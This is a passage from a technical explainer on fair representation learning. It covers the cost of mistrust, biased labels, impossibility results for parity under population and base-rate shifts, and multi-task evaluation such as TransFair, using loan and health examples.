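The researchers then corrupted the training data for one group and tested the models on clean data, so that the training and test distributions differed. Removal sometimes helped the affected group when the corruption changed how the disease appeared in its images and S was easy to recover from them. It gave little benefit when they dropped examples or changed labels. When S was hard to recover, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because features that reveal S also reveal the disease.

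### The cost of mistrust

A fair representation restricts every bank, including those that would have treated both groups fairly with the original data. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of mistrust. They measure a decision by

R = R_Y − λ · R_S,

where R_Y is the cost of errors in predicting the label, and R_S is the cost of errors if someone uses the decision to guess S. A high R_S is good, because it means the decision reveals little about group membership, and λ sets how much this matters. The cost of mistrust is the lowest R achievable from the representation minus the lowest R achievable from the original data.

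A bank can decide as well from the representation Z as from the original data exactly when the best rule for the original data would treat everyone with the same Z alike. Its decisions get worse when the encoder merges people whom that bank would have wanted to tell apart. A data owner who knows what the bank wants to predict can avoid this loss by releasing the best decision itself.

Suppose a cautious bank in the loan example wants to approve only 30% of each group. If it were trusted with the scores, it would choose 180 people from A and 120 from B, all with a score of 0.9, and 30 of the 300 would default. If it saw only "upper" and "lower", it would have to choose at random from each group's upper half. On average, 18 of the 180 borrowers from A and 36 of the 120 from B would then default, a total of 54. Both selections satisfy parity, so the 24 extra defaults result from not trusting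 the bank with the scores. Recording each person's rank within their group would avoid these extra defaults, but a bank with a different aim might still do worse than it would with the scores.

McNamara and colleagues also proved an upper limit on this cost, proportional to the average distance between people's original and transformed records. The limit is low if the encoder changes records only slightly and similar people have similar chances of a positive label and of belonging to each group. In experiments on Adult and on 7,214 criminal cases from Florida, the cost of mistrust rose as they put more weight on hiding S. The cost of errors in predicting the label rose only slightly, and less on Adult than on the Florida cases.

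*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) defines a similar "cost of fair representation", which compares the most accurate fair classifier on the original data with the most accurate classifier on the representation. The baseline for both measures is a bank that would choose to be fair. The same restrictions are a benefit if the bank would otherwise discriminate.

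### Are the losses real?

Most of these losses depend on labels that may be biased. In the earlier example of forgiven late payments, 80 of the 100 people in each group eventually repay, but the records count 20 of the women who repay as defaulters. A bank that approves exactly the people who repay satisfies parity and makes no mistakes. Measured against the records, however, it is wrong about 20% of the women, because the records are wrong about them. The sum of its error rates is then 0.20, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's theorem allows.

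*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) argues that accuracy on existing data is a problematic measure of performance, and that the trade-off disappears when one measures accuracy against an ideal distribution. It also shows when collecting more features about people can reduce the real-world trade-off by making positive and negative cases easier to tell apart.

*ABCFair* (2024) tested the argument by training several fairness methods on the biased labels of a school performance data set that also has unbiased labels. Greater fairness reduced accuracy against the biased labels, as usual, but increased it against the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the usual trade-off did worse when measured against the unbiased labels. This is direct evidence that a standard test can rank methods in the wrong order, although few data sets have both kinds of label.

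The reply works only if biased labels explain the difference in base rates. If the true base rates differ, enforcing parity does reduce accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives the conditions that a data set must meet if it came from a world that satisfies parity and its labels were later biased. It finds that one of the data sets it examines is unlikely to have arisen this way.

Someone who distrusts the labels also has a reason to prefer full independence to independence within each label class, because an encoder that simply copied biased repayment records would perfectly satisfy independence within each recorded class. Parikh and colleagues see no reason for that preference.

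## Does the guarantee carry over to new populations and new tasks?

The parity theorem covers any neutral downstream model, so a representation Z that is independent of S gives parity whether a bank predicts repayment or insurance claims. But the theorem assumes that new applicants come from the population in which Z and S are independent. A credit bureau that sells one representation to many banks can therefore promise parity across tasks, but generally not across populations.

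### Every useful rule fails in some population

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that any yes-or-no rule that does not treat everyone alike violates parity in some population. The proof has three steps:

1. If a rule approves some people and refuses others, there is someone in one group whom it approves and someone in the other group whom it refuses. If the rule treats all of A alike, for example, someone in B must get the opposite decision.
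2. Imagine a population in which half the people are like the first person and half are like the second.
3. In that population, the rule approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, so the parity gap is 1.

A fixed encoder that gives people at least two different values of Z allows such a rule, so it cannot guarantee parity in every population.

Randomness can limit the gap between groups. Suppose the bureau marks good risks "high" with probability 0.6 and everyone else with probability 0.4. The gap then cannot exceed 0.20, whatever the mix of applicants, but the mark contains little information about risk.

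The proof uses an extreme population, but milder changes are common. Suppose the bureau's marks are independent of S across a region, but one bank branch is next to an employer whose well-paid staff mostly belong to group A.

| Mark | Region, both groups | Branch, group A | Branch, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Low | 20% | 10% | 20% |

If the branch approves only people marked high, it approves 50% of A and 30% of B, although neither the encoder nor the rule has changed.

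### Which changes do harm

A change in group sizes alone does not break the guarantee. If B's share of applicants falls from 40% to 5% but each group keeps the same mix of marks, each group's approval rate stays the same.

This weakens one of Lechner and colleagues' examples. They imagine an encoder designed on data from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that fairness depends on the 80-to-37 ratio, which the designer could not have known. But parity compares approval rates within each group. If both groups at the branch have the region's usual marks, approving everyone marked high means approving about 24 of the 80 and 11 of the 37, or 30% of each group, so the approvals match the 80-to-37 ratio. The proof works by changing which members of each group apply, which the example doesn't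 do. Chance is a bigger problem at such a small branch, because the difference between the two approval rates has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Parity also holds if people's chances of applying depend only on their mark. For example, if people marked high are twice as likely as others to use a branch, regardless of group, the applicants there will be 46% high, 38% middle and 15% low in both groups.

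However, a change that affects both groups equally can still create a parity gap. The mark described earlier, which young women and older men share, is independent of sex when half of each sex is young. At a branch near a university, where 90% of the applicants of each sex are young, 90% of the women and 10% of the men have the mark. If the bank approves everyone who has it, the parity gap at that branch is 0.80.

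The size of the possible damage depends on how far each group's distribution of Z has moved. If p_A and p_B are the original distributions and q_A and q_B are the new ones, the triangle inequality gives

D_tv(q_A, q_B) ≤ D_tv(p_A, p_B) + D_tv(p_A, q_A) + D_tv(p_B, q_B).

At the branch near the employer, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.20, which is also the largest gap any rule can produce there.

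### Three kinds of data user

How much protection a representation must give depends on who uses it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user:

- A malicious user wants to discriminate. To protect people from this user, every rule based on Z must be fair.
- An accuracy-driven user wants as few errors as possible and ignores fairness. In this case, only the most accurate rules based on Z need to be fair.
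- A fairness-driven user looks for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate. Z only has to allow one such rule, with error at most ε and unfairness at most η.

The impossibility result for representations concerns malicious users, but the other two kinds of user can also have trouble at the branch near the employer. For example, an accuracy-driven bank might find that only people marked high are likely to repay. It would then approve only those people and unintentionally produce the full gap of 0.20.

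A fairness-driven bank would choose approval probabilities a, b and c for high, middle and low marks so that it approves both groups at the same rate. This requires 0.20a = 0.10b + 0.10c, so a must be the average of b and c. The bank therefore cannot favour better marks and also satisfy parity unless it uses data on group membership.

Whether extra data are harmful also depends on the kind of user. Adding a feature to Z can give a malicious user more ways to discriminate and a fairness-driven user more fair rules to choose from, but never fewer of either. For an accuracy-driven user, Lechner and colleagues prove that the same feature can make decisions more or less fair, as measured by equalized odds, depending on which other features are in Z.

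### What if the population is known and fixed?

Lechner and colleagues accept that a representation can guarantee parity when its designer knows the population and the population does not change. They object that this is rare, because loan applicants differ between banks, branches, loan sizes and dates. They also complain that researchers often leave the population undefined. Zemel and colleagues, for example, define parity for "a random element" of each group without saying how the element is chosen.

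*Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022), the published version, is slightly more cautious. The earlier paper called the attempt to build such representations "basically a futile effort", while the later one says the goals are out of reach "in most cases" and calls the obstacle to parity "conceptual". The later paper leaves out the fairness-driven user but keeps the 80-to-37 example. It also acknowledges that the worst selection of applicants may be unlikely in practice, but still says that any shift is likely to affect fairness. That claim is too broad, because a shift in group sizes alone does not affect fairness.

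The result therefore rules out a guarantee for all populations, but not one for a stated population. It leaves open how much parity worsens under realistic changes.

### When base rates diverge

Parikh and colleagues studied a change in base rates. They assumed that people with the same label and group keep the same features, but that the share of each group with a positive label changes. New diagnostic criteria could have this effect if they detect a disease better in one sex. If b_s is the new base rate in group s, the new distribution of Z in that group is

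q_s(z) = b_s · p(z | Y = 1, s) + (1 − b_s) · p(z | Y = 0, s).

The shift changes only the weights b_s and 1 − b_s. If Z is independent of S within each label class, then Z has the same distribution for both groups within each class, and this remains true after the shift. Whether Z is independent of S overall depends on the weights, so the shift can break that independence.

Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the bureau marks as "high" 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would default. Half of each group is then marked high. If a recession lowers B's base rate to 30%, the share of B marked high falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. A bank that approves people marked high now has a parity gap of 0.12, but its true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20% in both groups.

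Parikh and colleagues tested this by training encoders on data with equal base rates, then evaluating them on data in which the base rates differed by increasing amounts. For the largest difference, they removed three quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate.

| Training aim | Measure | Equal base rates | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z independent of S | Parity gap | 0.02 | 0.19 |
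| Z independent of S within each class | Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Z independent of S within each class | Parity gap | 0.01 | 0.32 |

After the shift, the encoder trained for overall independence lost parity, while the encoder trained for independence within each class kept its own guarantee. But the second encoder had a larger parity gap, 0.32 compared with 0.19, so it is not a better choice for someone who wants parity.

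Independence within each class can also fail under some changes. At the branch near the employer, members of A who would repay may have higher incomes than their counterparts elsewhere, which changes the distribution of Z within that class. Lechner and colleagues prove that equalized odds can fail badly when the mix of applicants changes, even if the rule that determines people's true labels stays the same.

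### One population, many tasks

Lechner and colleagues proved that equalized odds, unlike parity, generally cannot hold on several tasks in one population if the representation must also allow perfect predictions.

Suppose Z allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and insurance claims, and every rule based on Z satisfies equalized odds for both labels. One such rule approves loans for exactly the people who would make a claim. Equalized odds for repayment then means that the same share of each group would make a claim among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Swapping the labels gives the corresponding conditions for repayment among people who would and would not make a claim. Together, these conditions mean that each of the four combinations of labels must be equally common in both groups, so each label must have the same base rate in both groups.

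The 2022 version adds an exception for labels that are exact opposites, since perfectly predicting one also perfectly predicts the other. Shen and colleagues' limits for unknown tasks are consistent with this theorem, because they reach zero only when base rates are equal.

### Why one task is a poor test

A representation can give parity on every task and still be useless for most of them. Researchers often train an encoder with one label, called the proxy task, then judge it by a classifier's accuracy and parity gap on the same label. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* argues that this procedure cannot detect the loss of information that other tasks need.

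Let g be the classifier fitted to Z for the proxy task. If the data owner replaces Z with the single yes-or-no value g(Z), the accuracy and parity gap on the proxy task stay the same. The two representations would score equally on the usual evaluation, although the second contains only one recommendation. The second may even look better, because only four fixed rules can turn a yes-or-no value into a decision, which makes its fairness easier to check. An encoder designed to do well on this evaluation is effectively a fair classifier.

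The paper proposes a benchmark, TransFair, that evaluates the same representations on tasks the encoder has not seen. It sets four requirements:

- The data set must be large and include at least one new task that is largely unrelated to the proxy.
- An ordinary classifier should have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5 on each task, so that there is some unfairness to remove.
- The new tasks should vary in how closely they match the proxy.
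- An ordinary classifier should be right about 70–90% of the time, and at least five percentage points more often than someone who always guesses the more common label.

Researchers should then report the trade-off between accuracy and parity for all the tasks together. The benchmark has four new tasks for each of two data sets. In census data on about 184,000 Californians, the proxy is whether income exceeds $50,000, and the new tasks include predicting weeks worked and travel time to work. In health records, the proxy is whether a patient has a positive score on an index of serious illnesses, and the new tasks concern other conditions. The new labels agree with the proxy for 50% to 86% of people.

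The health results are more informative than the census results because an ordinary classifier's parity gap was only 0.05 to 0.07 on the census tasks, compared with 0.20 on the health task least related to the proxy. Some supposedly fair representations produced the even larger gaps mentioned earlier, which would have been impossible if Z had been independent of age, the sensitive attribute. The encoders may have removed the medical details needed for the new task but kept traces of age, leading the classifiers to rely on age instead.

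The tasks themselves were not too hard. FARE, the decision-tree encoder, achieved a reasonable trade-off on every new label when the researchers trained it directly on that label.

One remedy is to train encoders to preserve the original record rather than to predict one label. This made FARE much better on tasks weakly related to the proxy, but worse on closely related ones. Two other methods improved only slightly on some tasks and still did poorly on others. The change also made FARE's results less certain, because the researchers allowed up to 12,800 cells and its certificate is generally unavailable above 200. They tested only one kind of downstream classifier, a small neural network, so other models might recover more information about age.

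### Learning from many tasks at once

A data owner can train an encoder on many tasks instead of relying on one proxy. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) studies this approach for linear encoders. In its setting, each task has its own people and its own label. For example, one task is to predict exam scores at one school. The approach therefore addresses new populations and new tasks, provided they come from the same source as the training tasks.

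Their encoder makes the two groups' average Z equal in every training task, or nearly equal if exact equality would remove too much information. Let M be the squared distance between the groups' averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected value of M on a new task is at most

(average M on the training tasks) + 96 · L/T + 6 · √(v · L/T), with L = ln(8r²/δ).

Here T is the number of training tasks, r is the smaller of T and the number of features, and v measures how much the groups' average features differ in the training tasks. The last two terms shrink as T grows.

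This limit is very weak at realistic numbers of tasks. The school data have 139 schools and 22 features. With δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 7.8, which is already above 4, the largest value M can take under the theorem's assumptions. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 10,800 tasks. Equal averages do not guarantee parity either once a bank applies a cut-off.

The experiments were more encouraging. Oneto and colleagues trained an encoder on all but one of the tasks, froze it, and fitted a linear model for the remaining task. The sensitive attribute was gender. They measured disparity as the difference between the groups' rates of receiving each prediction, averaged over the possible predictions.

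| New task from | Disparity without constraint | Disparity with constraint | Error without constraint | Error with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London schools (exam scores) | 0.088 | 0.022 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| University of Genoa (grades) | 0.075 | 0.015 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.128 | 0.016 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

The constraint reduced disparity by at least three quarters and raised the error slightly. Some fairness was still lost in the transfer, since disparity on the school tasks used in training was only 0.011. Averaging also makes the figures look small. For film ratings from 1 to 5, a disparity of 0.016 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.04, and 0.128 to 0.32. Each new task came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the results do not show what would happen with a very different population.

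### What a data owner can do

A new task often brings a new population. Mortgages and student loans, for example, attract different applicants. Zemel and colleagues tested their encoder by predicting age, a second label for the same population. An encoder that passes such a test may still need checking before a bank uses it for a new product.

The simplest check is to measure parity again on the new population. A bank that knows its applicants' groups can do this before any loan falls due. It needs up to about 770 people from each group to estimate one decision's parity gap to within about five percentage points. A branch with 117 applicants would have to pool several months of data. The owner of a FARE encoder can cover every possible decision by keeping the same tree and recalculating its certificate from a new sample.

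If the gap is too large, the owner can refit the encoder. Banks would then have to refit their own models, because the values of Z would have new meanings. A bank that kept both the old and the new values for the same people might also recover S by combining them, as with any two data releases.

FairTFM would make refitting easier, but Kenfack and colleagues tested its embeddings on random splits of each data set, so the examples and the new people came from the same population. A bank would need examples from its current applicants.

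The owner can also limit what the certificate covers. Even the guarantee in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* covers only the population from which the test sample came. Lechner and Ben-David recommend that any claim about a fair representation specify the tasks and populations it covers, and that users ideally be able to test the claim on a sample of limited size. A credit bureau, for example, could limit its certificate to personal-loan applicants in one region during one year and require a new test for any other use.
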